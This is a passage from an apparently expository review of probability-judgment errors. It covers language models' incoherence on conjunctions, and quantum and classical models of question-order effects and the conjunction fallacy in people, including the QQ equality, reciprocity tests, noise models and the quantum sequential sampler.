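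All seven models were nearly exact on plain calculations with every probability stated. The residuals were largest when the evidence was verbal, such as "almost always correct", and X was itself a conjunction of several claims. On these problems, the average residual reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Haiku and DeepSeek tended to give direct answers above the ones calculated from their cases, which would be consistent with overestimating conjunctions. Gemini's direct answers tended to be below the calculated ones. These tendencies were small compared with the variation between problems, so subtracting a fixed amount from a model's answers wouldn't correct them.

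Longer reasoning didn't make the answers more coherent. The two models with the smallest residuals used about 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used nearly 17,000. Because the models differ in many other ways, Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. The wording that led to more reasoning didn't produce more coherent answers than the others.

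Less coherent answers were also less accurate in every model, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 between the size of the residual and the error in the direct answer. Part of this correlation is automatic, because when two answers to the same question differ widely, at least one must be far from the truth. A large residual can therefore be a sign that a probability is unreliable, even when nobody knows the correct one.

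### Conjunction effects in preferences

These experiments all test probability judgments. A model could give coherent election forecasts and still choose between privacy and truthfulness based on which is labeled A. Testing for a similar effect in preferences requires a different rule. Adding a condition cannot make an event more likely, but adding something useful to a set of goods should not make the set less valuable.

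People sometimes break that rule. Hsee (1998) asked people to judge a dinnerware set with 24 intact pieces and a larger one with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who judged the sets separately rated the smaller one more favourably, even though the broken pieces could simply be thrown away, but people who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Hsee's explanation is that people who judge an item alone rely on features that are easy to evaluate, such as whether anything is broken, rather than on more important ones that are hard to judge without a comparison.

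No one seems to have published a direct test of this kind on language models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It checks whether models rank an investment portfolio above another that has both a lower expected return and a higher risk. But neither portfolio contains the other, and the models see both together, which removed the effect in people.

There is evidence that models' ratings depend on whether outcomes are presented separately or together. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked models to rate gains and losses of different sizes. When each outcome had its own prompt, each further increase in size had less effect on the rating. When one prompt contained all the outcomes, the ratings rose almost in proportion to size. Separate prompts could therefore make seven extra plates add little to a set's rating, but the larger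 set would still rate at least as high as the smaller one unless its broken pieces lowered the rating.

A proper test would ask a model to value the 24 pieces and the larger set in separate new conversations, then to compare them in a single prompt. Researchers could do the same with policies, such as one that protects privacy and another that protects privacy and also funds a small park. They would have to check that the model values the addition by itself and sees no conflict between the two parts, because it isn't a mistake to prefer privacy alone to privacy plus an unwelcome tax.

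## How does quantum probability explain order effects and conjunction errors?

Quantum models of judgment explain order effects and conjunction errors with the same assumption, that answering a question changes the belief that produces the next answer. The simplest of these models is the *projective model*. Wang and Busemeyer applied it to question order, and Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues (2011) applied it to conjunctions in *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*. They developed the model for people, and the evidence discussed here also comes from people.

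### Beliefs as directions

In ordinary probability theory, an event is a set of possibilities. The possibilities in which A and B are both true are the same ones in which B and A are both true, so the order of two questions can't matter unless the theory counts "A came first" as an extra fact. The projective model replaces these sets with geometry, and has four rules:

- A person's belief is an arrow of length 1, called a unit vector.
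- Each answer to a question is a direction, with "yes" and "no" at right angles to each other.
- The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's *projection*, the shadow it casts on the line for that answer.
- After the person answers, the arrow points along that projection and has length 1 again.

If the angle between the belief and an answer is θ, the projection has length cos θ and the answer has probability cos² θ. By Pythagoras' theorem, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1.

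Suppose "yes to A" is at 0 degrees, "yes to B" is at 30 degrees, and a person's belief is at 20 degrees. Whichever question comes first, the calculation is simple:

P(yes to A) = cos² 20° = 0.88

P(yes to B) = cos² 10° = 0.97

Now suppose A comes first. A person who says yes to A moves to 0 degrees, which is 30 degrees from "yes to B", and then says yes to B with probability cos² 30° = 0.75. A person who says no to A moves to 90 degrees, which is 60 degrees from "yes to B", and says yes to B with probability cos² 60° = 0.25. Together:

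P(yes to B, asked second) = 0.88 × 0.75 + 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.69

The same steps in the other order give A a probability of 0.73.

| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to A | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Yes to B | 0.97 | 0.69 |

The belief starts between the two questions' "yes" lines, close to both. Answering the first question moves it onto that question's "yes" or "no" line, which usually takes it further from the other question's "yes" line.

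Order matters here because the two questions use different axes. When questions can share one set of axes, they are *compatible*, and the model predicts no order effect and gives the same results as ordinary probability theory. Wang and Busemeyer expect people to treat questions as *incompatible* when the combination is unfamiliar and people have to work out an answer on the spot.

Incompatibility may also save mental effort. In an example from Busemeyer and colleagues, someone thinks about feminism, age and sexual orientation in eight combinations, and about profession and salary in another eight. Representing beliefs about every joint combination takes 64 dimensions. The person can instead use a single eight-dimensional space with a different set of axes for each subject, but then has to consider the two subjects one after the other.

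In these larger spaces, an answer can be a *subspace*, such as a plane, instead of a single line. For example, "Linda is a feminist" covers both young and old feminists, so it takes up several dimensions. The rules stay the same, except that the arrow casts its shadow on the whole subspace.

### Deriving the QQ equality

In the worked example, the two answers match with probability 0.75 in both orders, because after either first answer the belief lies 30 degrees from the same answer to the other question. Wang and Busemeyer proved that the probability of matching answers is the same in both orders for any number of dimensions.

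Let A be the *projector* for "yes to A", the operation that replaces a vector with its projection onto that answer. The projector for "no" is then 1 − A, where 1 is the operation that leaves a vector unchanged. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so AA = A.

If the belief is S, saying yes to A and then yes to B produces the vector BAS. Its squared length is the probability of those two answers, and it equals the scalar product of S with ABAS. Physicists call this number the expectation of ABA. Two "no" answers have a probability equal to the expectation of (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A). The probability of agreement is therefore the expectation of the sum:

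ABA + (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A)

= ABA + (1 − A) − (1 − A)B(1 − A)

= ABA + 1 − A − B + AB + BA − ABA

= 1 − A − B + AB + BA

Swapping A and B leaves the last line unchanged, so agreement is equally likely in both orders, and so is disagreement. This is the QQ equality. It holds for any belief and any angles. It also holds for a population whose members have different beliefs and axes, because averaging the probabilities for each order keeps them equal. The equality requires only that nothing except the first answer changes the belief between the questions.

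The Clinton and Gore poll shows what the equality allows. The table covers the 879 respondents who answered yes or no to both questions.

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Yes to Clinton only | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Yes to Gore only | 17.7% | 19.9% |

When Gore came first, "yes to both" was seven points more common and "no to both" almost eight points less common. But the share of people who said yes to one question and no to the other was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. The difference between these shares has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the poll is compatible with the equality, but a violation of three or four points could easily have gone undetected.

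### Seventy national surveys

In 2014, Wang, Busemeyer and two colleagues tested the equality on 70 national surveys and two laboratory experiments. *What Is Quantum Cognition* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2015) summarises the survey results. For each survey, the researchers calculated how much question order changed the share answering "yes to A, no to B" and the share answering "no to A, yes to B". The equality requires these two changes to be equal and opposite. Across the surveys, the changes had a correlation of −0.82 and lay close to the predicted line. This is a demanding test for a psychological model because the prediction has no adjustable numbers to improve the fit.

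The 70 surveys contain at most 31 different pairs of questions. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2016) lists the questions. In 26 surveys, the pair was approval of the president and satisfaction with the country, and in another 15 it was approval of the Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress. Surveys with no order effect satisfy the equality automatically, so only surveys with an effect test it.

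The two laboratory experiments, about racial hostility and affirmative action, each had fewer than 230 participants. Disagreement differed between the orders by 7.6 points in the first and 4.3 in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the standard errors were about six and five points, so these experiments could have detected only large violations.

The clearest exception among the polls is a 1999 Gallup poll about admitting two banned baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, to the sport's Hall of Fame. When the Rose question came first, 34% of people gave different answers about the two men, compared with 19% when the Jackson question came first. Wang and Busemeyer point out that interviewers introduced each question with background information, about Rose's gambling or the money Jackson was accused of taking from gamblers. People therefore received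 new information between the questions, and the equality is only predicted to hold when they don't. This explanation is plausible, but Wang and Busemeyer applied it to results that were already public. A better test would give people both pieces of background before either question and check whether the equality then holds. The baseball poll isn't on Boyer-Kassem and colleagues' list of the 70 surveys.

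### The Linda problem as an order effect

To explain the conjunction fallacy, Busemeyer and colleagues also assume that people judge "feminist and bank teller" one description at a time, and that they start with the more likely one because it fits the story better and comes to mind sooner.

Suppose the belief after reading about Linda is at 0 degrees, "feminist" is at 30 degrees and "bank teller" is at 80 degrees. Then:

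P(bank teller) = cos² 80° = 0.03

P(feminist, then bank teller) = cos² 30° × cos² 50° = 0.75 × 0.41 = 0.31

The conjunction comes out about ten times as probable as "bank teller" alone. In Busemeyer and colleagues' interpretation, people find it hard to imagine the Linda of the story working in a bank, but once they think of her as a feminist, they lose some details of the story and can more easily imagine that some feminists are bank tellers.

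This result breaks the law of total probability. Linda can be a bank teller and a feminist, with probability 0.31, or a bank teller and not a feminist, with probability 0.25 × 0.59 = 0.15. By the law, "bank teller" should have a probability of 0.46. But when someone considers "bank teller" directly, the model adds the projections for the two routes before squaring them:

cos 30° × cos 50° + cos 120° × cos 40° = 0.56 − 0.38 = 0.17

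The square of 0.17 is 0.03. The two routes have opposite signs and mostly cancel, which is called *interference*. The interference disappears if the person first decides whether Linda is a feminist.

Busemeyer and Wang describe an experiment that shows a similar effect outside the Linda problem. Participants saw faces and decided whether to "attack" or "withdraw". For faces that usually belonged to the "bad guys", they attacked 69% of the time when that was their only decision, but 59% when they first had to say whether the face belonged to a good guy or a bad guy. Even after they had called a face a bad guy, they attacked only 63% of the time. If participants had only been stating what they already thought when they categorized the face, their overall attack rate should have been the same in both conditions.

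The model can produce the disjunction fallacy with the same angles. It calculates the probability of "feminist or bank teller" as one minus the probability that Linda is neither, again starting with the more likely part, "not a bank teller". This gives 1 − 0.97 × 0.41 = 0.60, less than the 0.75 for "feminist" alone. Busemeyer and colleagues compare the model with average judgments from a 1984 experiment on the Linda problem.

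| Description of Linda | Worked example | People's average |
|---|---|---|
| Feminist | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Feminist or bank teller | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Feminist and bank teller | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Bank teller | 0.03 | 0.26 |

The angles are arbitrary, so the close match in some rows means little. The ranking is more informative, because Busemeyer and colleagues show that the model must produce this order for the four judgments if both fallacies occur and the story makes "feminist but not a bank teller" more likely than "neither".

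### Why double fallacies can't occur

The projective model can't produce a double fallacy, because of a simple multiplication:

P(first, then second) = P(first) × P(second, given the first)

The last factor is at most 1, so the conjunction can never be more probable than the part the person considers first, though it can be more probable than the second. This is true in any number of dimensions.

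The same formula predicts when single fallacies occur. The conjunction has to lie between the less likely part and the more likely one, so it can exceed the less likely part only slightly when the two are about equally likely. Busemeyer and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment that fits this prediction. When the two events had average ratings of 0.77 and 0.23, the conjunction was rated 0.38. When the ratings were 0.76 and 0.69, the conjunction was rated 0.67, so there was no error on average. A rule that averages the two probabilities also predicts this pattern, so the result doesn't favour the quantum model over averaging.

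The order of the ratings should also matter. If people rate the unlikely event first, they should start from it when they rate the conjunction, and the fallacy should disappear. In a 2003 experiment, people who rated the conjunction first gave it 0.26 on average, compared with 0.18 for the unlikely event. When they rated the unlikely event first, the averages were 0.17 and 0.14, and the difference was no longer significant.

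Double fallacies are harder to reconcile with the model. Busemeyer and colleagues describe them as infrequent and attribute them to random error when both events seem very likely. Yet people committed them on more than one in five conjunctions in the 2020 election survey. Random error would have to be large to produce so many. Later models, such as the quantum sequential sampler, add noisy sampling to the quantum process.

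### The reciprocity tests

When each answer is a single direction, the model makes a much stricter prediction than the QQ equality. The probability of saying yes to B after yes to A depends only on the angle between the two directions, and the angle from A to B is the same as the angle from B to A. This symmetry is called *reciprocity*. With two yes/no questions, it requires four probabilities to be equal. In the Clinton and Gore poll, they were far apart:

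- 92% of those who first said yes about Clinton then said yes about Gore.
- 74% of those who first said yes about Gore then said yes about Clinton.
- 62% of those who first said no about Clinton then said no about Gore.
- 89% of those who first said no about Gore then said no about Clinton.

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues ran this test on the 70 surveys and two laboratory experiments, and 65 of the 72 failed it. The seven that passed showed no significant order effect, so they didn't need a quantum model. Differences between respondents don't explain the failures, because under the simple version the four probabilities should be equal on average even if people have different beliefs and different angles.

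Defenders of the model can reply that an answer may be a subspace with several dimensions. Two people who say yes to the same question can then hold different beliefs within that subspace, so no single angle determines how they answer the next question. Wang and Busemeyer allowed for this from the start and used two dimensions only for illustration. With this reply, failing the reciprocity test no longer counts against the model, but the model loses one of its most precise predictions. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues suggest a way to recover it. Many quantum models assume that broad answers are built from elementary ones, each with its own direction. If researchers could identify questions with elementary answers, reciprocity should hold for those questions.

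The QQ equality still holds when projective models have more dimensions, so a violation counts against any projective model. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2015), in *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements*, show that models outside quantum theory can also satisfy the equality, so satisfying it doesn't prove that a process is quantum.

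The quantum account of the conjunction fallacy works only if the two questions are incompatible, so people who answer them separately should show an order effect. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2018) tested this prediction with 1,152 French students. The students read about Linda or one of three other characters known to produce the fallacy, then answered two yes/no questions, such as "is Linda a feminist?" and "is Linda a bank teller?", in one order or the other.

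Reciprocity failed in all seven versions of the experiment. A significant order effect appeared in only two, and in another two the data ruled out an effect of ten points or more. The QQ equality clearly failed in one version, in which unpaid students read about Linda. They answered the two questions differently 55% of the time in one order and 35% in the other. Unlike respondents in the baseball poll, they received no new information between the questions.

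These results are a serious problem for the claim that one mechanism explains both effects, but they don't settle it. In three of the seven versions, the test neither found nor ruled out an order effect. The students also never judged a conjunction, so the experiment can't show whether those who would commit the fallacy are the ones whose answers depend on order. And a yes/no answer may affect a belief differently from the silent steps in estimating a probability. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues reply that the model's proponents use the same rules for both tasks, so the predictions should carry over.

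### When people repeat an answer

The projective model also has trouble accounting for memory. If someone says yes to A and is asked A again immediately, the model predicts another yes with certainty, because the belief already points in that direction. But if they answer B in between, the belief moves to the answer they give to B. In the worked example, a person who has said yes to A would then say yes again with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.63, so more than a third of these people would contradict their first answer.

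Khrennikov (2023), in *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling*, holds that people in ordinary surveys would repeat their first answer. If a projective model makes people always repeat their answers in this way, the two questions must be compatible for the belief in question, and the order effect disappears. Adding dimensions to the model doesn't prevent this.

There is little evidence about whether people repeat their answer to A when they are asked it again after B. Khrennikov knew of only one experiment, and other researchers had questioned its design. Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgement and decision*, report that some participants in that experiment changed their answer to A and others repeated it. But the participants had been told to reconsider A after answering B, which probably encouraged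 changes.

The proposed solution is to drop the rule that an answer always projects the belief. Physicists use a more general description of measurement, called an *instrument*, which specifies the probability of each result and the state that follows it but doesn't require a projection. Masanao Ozawa and Andrei Khrennikov were the first to use instruments to combine order effects, the QQ equality and repeated answers in one model. In their model, everyone starts with a definite opinion on both questions, and there are three types of people. The first type never changes opinion. After answering one question, people of the second type switch their opinion on the other if the two opinions match, and people of the third type switch if they differ.

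This model satisfies the QQ equality because the share of people who answer the two questions differently is the same in both orders. By the time they hear the second question, everyone of the second type has two different opinions and everyone of the third type has two matching ones, whichever question came first. The opinion a person has just expressed never changes, so people always repeat it. Ordinary probabilities for the three types and their starting opinions would give the same results, without interference or incompatible questions.

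Two other models still treat the questions as incompatible but add a separate memory of earlier answers. In an earlier model by Busemeyer, some people judge A afresh when they hear it again, while others recall their first answer and repeat it. In the model that Busemeyer and colleagues proposed in 2025, people always repeat an answer they remember and otherwise answer from their current belief. Both models treat the first answers to A and B exactly as the projective model does, so they still predict order effects and the QQ equality. They also allow people to repeat an answer they have begun to doubt, because the intervening question can change the belief without changing the memory. Only the earlier model allows some people to change their answer and others to repeat it. An experiment that asked A, B and then A again, without inviting people to reconsider, would show whether that flexibility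 is needed.

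## Can classical probability explain the same patterns?

Classical probability can reproduce any question order effect if the model lets answering one question change the state of mind that produces the next answer. Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, proved this for essentially any set of answers to questions asked in sequence. Their construction needs only a list of mental states and ordinary probabilities for each answer in each state and for moving from one state to another. Order effects therefore rule out only classical models in which answering a question leaves a person's state of mind unchanged.

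The proof doesn't favour classical accounts, because a model that can fit every possible result predicts nothing. The relevant test is whether a specific classical account with few adjustable parameters predicts people's answers as accurately as a quantum one does.

### Repeating the first answer

The simplest classical account of order effects is that some people repeat themselves. Suppose a pollster asks about A and then B. With probability *r*, the respondent gives the same answer again. Otherwise, the respondent answers B as if it had come first. If *a* and *b* are the shares who say yes when each question comes first, then:

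yes to B, asked second = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

yes to A, asked second = *rb* + (1 − *r*)*a*

A repeated answer always matches the first one, so the two answers can differ only when the respondent answers afresh:

disagreement = (1 − *r*) × [*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*]

Swapping *a* and *b* leaves this formula unchanged, so people's two answers differ from each other equally often in both orders. Kang uses this to prove that symmetric repetition satisfies the QQ equality exactly, even though question order shifts the answers whenever *a* and *b* differ.

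In the Clinton and Gore poll, *a* is 0.50 and *b* is 0.68. Setting *r* to 0.45 gives these results:

| | Repetition model | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to Gore, asked second | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Yes to Clinton, asked second | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Disagreement, in either order | 0.275 | about 0.22 |

The model matches the order effects but predicts too much disagreement. Part of the gap is because the poll's disagreement rate of 0.22 covers only the 879 people who answered yes or no to both questions. Their first answers were more favourable, at 0.53 for Clinton and 0.76 for Gore. Using those figures lowers the predicted disagreement only to 0.265 and makes the prediction for Clinton worse, at 0.64 compared with the 0.59 observed in this group.

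Correlated attitudes could close the gap. Suppose half of the respondents like the administration, and say yes about Clinton 75% of the time and about Gore 88% of the time. The other half say yes 25% and 48% of the time. The averages are still 50% and 68%, and with *r* at 0.45 the order effects stay the same. But disagreement falls to 22%, because people who trust one man now tend to trust the other even when they answer afresh. The QQ equality still holds, since it holds within each half and both orders contain the same mix of people. However, the strength of the correlation is an extra adjustable number, and if a researcher chooses it to match the disagreement rate, the model hasn't predicted that rate.

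Two other predictions are harder to adjust. Under symmetric repetition, one answer must rise by exactly as much as the other falls, even if some people repeat themselves more than others. Clinton's seven-point rise and Gore's eight-point fall fit this well. But David Moore of Gallup, who published those results, also described order effects in which both answers rise or both fall, and simple repetition can't produce either pattern.

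The second prediction is that order effects are larger when the first answers to the two questions are further apart, because each shift equals *r* times that gap. Kang reports that Wang and colleagues tested this on their human data and found a correlation of just 0.04.

Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018), in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*, defend a broader class of these *repeat-choice* models. They report that these models either guarantee the QQ equality or make it very likely, and account for the survey data about as well as the quantum model does. They also argue that Wang and colleagues' tests wrongly treat all respondents as alike, which can lead researchers to reject a true classical model. For example, the people most likely to repeat an answer might be those who feel the same about both politicians. They would often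 repeat an answer without causing an order effect, so the size of the effect would reveal little about the gap between the first answers. This defence is reasonable, but ordinary polls can't confirm it, because each person answers in only one order and the data don't show who is repeating an answer.

Repetition also has to be equally common after a yes and after a no for the equality to hold exactly. If it isn't, and the rates are the same in both orders, Kang shows that the disagreement rates differ by

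(*r* after no − *r* after yes) × (*a* − *b*).

With rates of 0.4 and 0.5, the Clinton and Gore figures give a difference of 1.8 points. That is less than the poll's standard error of about 2.8 points, so a mild tendency to repeat "yes" more than "no" would go unnoticed in a single poll.

### When shifted answers aren't enough

*Contextuality-by-Default*, a theory developed by Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala, treats "Clinton, asked first" and "Clinton, asked second" as two different random variables, so their yes rates can differ without paradox. Researchers can use the theory to test whether the context changes anything beyond what those different rates require.

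Each person who heard the Clinton question first can be paired with someone who heard the Gore question first. Among the 879 respondents, Clinton's yes rate differed between the orders by about 5 points, so at least 5% of pairs must give different answers about him. By the same reasoning, at least 9.5% must differ about Gore. If some pairing reaches both minimums at once, the two people in every remaining pair answer both questions identically, so the share who trust only one of the two men can differ between the orders by at most 5 + 9.5 points.

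Kang writes the resulting test as

|difference in disagreement between the orders| ≤ |shift in A| + |shift in B|.

If the left side is larger, the data have *residual contextuality*, meaning the shifts in the separate answers can't account for all of the context dependence. For example, if the two yes rates shift by 2 and 3 points, the limit is 5 points. A 4-point difference in disagreement is within that limit, but an 8-point difference exceeds it by 3. In the Clinton and Gore poll, the left side is 0.4 points and the right side is about 15.

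Data that satisfy the QQ equality always pass this test, because the left side is zero. The projective model's best-known success, predicting that equality, is therefore evidence against residual contextuality in those surveys. Passing doesn't identify the cause of the shifts, though, since repetition and the projective model both produce data that pass.

### Coherent beliefs read with errors

Repetition can't explain the conjunction fallacy, which also appears when people judge probabilities without having answered an earlier yes/no question. In the leading classical explanations, people have coherent beliefs but consult them imperfectly.

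In *probability theory plus noise*, which Costello and Watts (2017), in *Mathematical invariants in people’s probabilistic reasoning*, use to explain several biases at once, people estimate a probability by recalling examples and counting. To judge how often it rains, someone might recall a number of days and count the rainy ones. The person miscounts each example with probability *d*, which is below one half. An example counts as rainy if it was rainy and the person read it correctly, or if it was dry and the person misread it, so the average judgment is

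P × (1 − *d*) + (1 − P) × *d* = (1 − 2*d*)P + *d*.

This pulls every judgment towards 50%. To produce the conjunction fallacy on average, the model also assumes that people make more errors with complex descriptions. Here is an invented example for Linda:

| | Underlying probability | Error rate | Average judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| Feminist and bank teller | 4% | 15% | 18% |

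Even with an error rate of 10% for both, the average judgments would be 14% and 13%. Individual judgments vary around these averages, so many people would still rate the conjunction higher by chance.

The *Bayesian sampler* explains the same pull towards 50% as sensible caution. In an example from Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, someone at a village fair wonders how likely they are to hit a coconut with a ball. They can remember only one throw, which hit. Concluding that they will always hit would be rash, so they combine the memory with a prior expectation, which amounts to adding β imaginary hits and β imaginary misses:

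judgment = (number of hits + β) / (number of throws + 2β)

With β = 1, one hit in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1. If that throw also knocked the coconut off its stick, the person gives "hit and knocked off" a probability of 2/3 and "hit but not knocked off" 1/3. These add up to 1, but they should add up to the 2/3 given to "hit". The judgments are incoherent, but Zhu and colleagues argue that the prior makes estimates from small samples more accurate. They explain conjunction fallacies by assuming that people draw fewer samples for conjunctions, which gives the prior more weight.

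For a sample of size *N*, the sampler's average judgment follows the noise formula exactly, with *d* = β/(*N* + 2β). The two models can therefore predict the same average judgments for single events, conjunctions and disjunctions. Their predictions differ for conditional probabilities and for the spread of individual judgments. In two experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that the Bayesian sampler predicted average judgments better. Which model fitted the spread better depended on how many samples the researchers assumed people draw.

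### Sums that should equal zero

Costello and Watts test the noise model with combinations of probabilities that must equal zero if people are coherent. In the noise model, each judgment of an event contributes an error of *d*. These errors cancel when a combination adds as many judgments as it subtracts. If it adds two and subtracts one, an error of *d* remains.

| Combination | Noise model | People's average |
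|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0.01 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) | *d* | 0.26 |
| P(A and B) + P(B and not A) − P(B) | *d* | 0.23 |
| P(B given A) × P(A) − P(A given B) × P(B) | 0 | 0.006 |
| P(A and B) − P(A given B) × P(B) | about *d*/2 | 0.12 |
| P(A and B) − P(B given A) × P(A) | about *d*/2 | 0.12 |

A single value of *d*, about 0.25, fits all six rows, which is impressive for a model with one adjustable number. However, the predictions assume that people make no more errors with conjunctions than with single events. If the error rate for compound events were 0.05 higher, the first combination would average 0.1 × (P(A) + P(B) − 1), which is −0.04 for events with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4. Assuming a higher error rate for compound events makes the conjunction fallacy appear in average judgments, but it also means the terms no longer quite cancel.

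In an earlier paper, Costello and Watts (2016), in *A test of two models of probability judgment*, directly compared the noise model with the quantum one. Sixty-eight people judged nine pairs of weather events in Ireland, such as "cold" and "sunny". The strictest test used

P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

The quantum model predicts zero if people consider the two events in a fixed order. The noise model predicts 2*d*, because it adds three errors and subtracts one. The average was positive for all nine pairs and about 0.50 overall, twice the value of *d* (0.25) that fits the later table.

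The fixed order is a weak point in this test. In Busemeyer and colleagues' original quantum model, people start with the more likely part of each conjunction when neither event causes the other, so the order can vary between conjunctions about the same two events. Costello and Watts set this rule aside because people would have to judge both events before they knew which was more likely, and the order of those judgments would matter too.

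With the angles from the earlier Linda example (30 degrees for "feminist" and 80 for "bank teller"), the rule gives 0.43 for the strict combination instead of zero. But it also gives −0.13 for the first combination in the table. People's average for that combination was 0.01, and it stayed close to zero for individual pairs of events. A quantum model can therefore explain some of the positive results without noise, but has more trouble explaining why the first combination is close to zero.

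Defenders of the quantum model can also reply that weather is familiar enough for the questions to be compatible. But the original version would then predict zero for every combination, so it would also need a source of noise to fit the data.

### Extending noise to question order

To cover order effects as well, Costello and Watts add priming to the noise model. Examples that a person has just counted as B stay active in memory, so they are more likely to come up when the person judges A. If *s* is the strength of this effect, the answer to A changes by

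*s*(1 − 2*d*)² × [P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)].

Costello and Watts prove that this priming model satisfies the QQ equality. But the model uses the same formula for both questions, so asking either one second must move its answer by the same amount in the same direction. It therefore can't reproduce the Clinton–Gore poll, the best-known poll that satisfies the equality, because Clinton's rating rose when he was asked about second and Gore's fell. Allowing for differences between respondents doesn't help, because if the two shifts are equal for each person, their averages are equal too.

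*Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (Moreira and de Barros, 2021) proposes a different classical model, in which each question is a small experiment that leads people to discover what they think and update their related beliefs. Order effects arise because people believe that the two questions are connected. The model allows the QQ equality to fail, so a further explanation is needed for why it usually holds. The Clinton and Gore averages are also hard to explain with this model. In the model, someone who is evenly divided about Clinton doesn't change their view of Gore after answering. But respondents as a whole were evenly split on Clinton, and Gore still lost eight points. The model might be able to explain this drop through individual differences, but not from the averages alone.

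Other sampling models may be more flexible. *The samplr package*, which describes software for simulating them, includes an example in which making a choice shifts a later estimate towards that choice in some cases and away from it in others.

### The quantum sequential sampler

Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) made the largest direct comparison of the two approaches in *Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments*. They recruited 1,451 people for a survey about the 2020 election and analysed the answers of 1,162. GPT-5 later answered the same survey questions.

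Their model, the *quantum sequential sampler*, has two stages. The first produces a subjective probability, using ordinary probability plus an adjustable amount of interference. When the interference is zero, this stage is fully classical. The second stage turns the subjective probability into a rating. The rating starts from a range of values centred on 50 and drifts up or down as the person considers the evidence. As a rough approximation, the average judgment is

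½ + α(2P − 1) + *b*,

where α is the strength of the evidence and *b* is a general tendency to give high or low ratings.

The last term matters because people's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to about 1.2. In the formula they add up to 1 + 2*b*, so a *b* of 0.1 would explain the excess. The noise model and the Bayesian sampler both require an average total of exactly 1.

Huang and colleagues compared the models using the BIC, a score that measures how well a model fits and penalises it for each adjustable parameter. They also fitted the models to the data without the conjunctions and used the fitted models to predict the conjunctions, then did the same for the disjunctions. Lower scores are better in every column.

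| Model | Adjustable numbers per person | Mean BIC | Predicting conjunctions | Predicting disjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum sequential sampler | 10 | 616.5 | 183.8 | 209.6 |
| Same model without interference | 9 | 618.3 | 185.8 | 217.0 |
| Bayesian sampler | 9 | 662.9 | 231.2 | 204.7 |

The quantum model beats the Bayesian sampler by 46.4 points on the BIC, but only 1.8 of those points come from interference, and a fully classical model with the same second stage does almost as well. On average, the result supports Huang and colleagues' account of how people produce ratings much more than it supports quantum probability.

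Their best reply is that the average hides differences between people. Interference significantly improved the fit for 576 of the 1,162 participants, compared with about 58 expected by chance. With a much stricter threshold (*p* < 0.00008), it still did so for 95. The model also needs interference to explain conjunction fallacies as more than random variation. Its second stage treats all questions alike, so it can make a conjunction seem more likely than one of its parts on average only if the subjective probabilities already have that order, and without interference they cannot.

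A defender of classical probability can answer that the version with interference did better only because no other added flexibility was tested. Both classical accounts of the conjunction fallacy assume that people handle complex questions less reliably, but the version without interference uses the same α for every question. Giving conjunctions and disjunctions their own α would also bring the total to ten adjustable numbers. Huang and colleagues did not test that version, so we can't tell from their results whether explaining people's answers requires quantum interference or just a separate α for harder questions.

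The Bayesian sampler was at a disadvantage too. Its prior gives yes and no equal weight, which forces the estimated probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1 on average. With two samples and a prior worth two imaginary yeses and one imaginary no, the average total would be 1.2. Huang and colleagues also changed how the model produces answers. In Zhu and colleagues' original model, people report the average of their updated beliefs, which allows only a few possible answers when the sample is small. To fit ratings from 0 to 100, Huang and colleagues' version assumes that people report a random draw from those beliefs instead, which adds variation.

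Both sides face the charge of being too flexible. Huang and colleagues object that classical models need separate samples, or extra noise, for conjunctions. They also object that the noise formula pulls even impossible events towards 50%. If *d* is 0.25, the formula predicts that people will give an average probability of 25% to a flying cat made of cheese being outside their house. Huang and colleagues also cite evidence of conjunction fallacies where all the probabilities are above 50%. Extra noise can't produce these on average, because it would pull the conjunction down towards 50%.

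But the quantum sequential sampler is harder to test than the projective model. When the chosen interference would produce impossible probabilities, the sampler reduces it, and the QQ equality can then fail. The sampler's good fit therefore doesn't further support the equality.

Neither approach has a convincing explanation for double fallacies. Huang and colleagues classify 62% of people's conjunction errors as double, while Imannezhad and colleagues give 37% for participants in the same survey. The two figures add up to almost 100%, so one of the papers may have swapped the labels. Even the lower figure is a problem for the quantum sequential sampler, which, like the projective model, can produce double fallacies only through random variation. Extra noise can produce them on average when both events are unlikely, but the survey also included many likely events.

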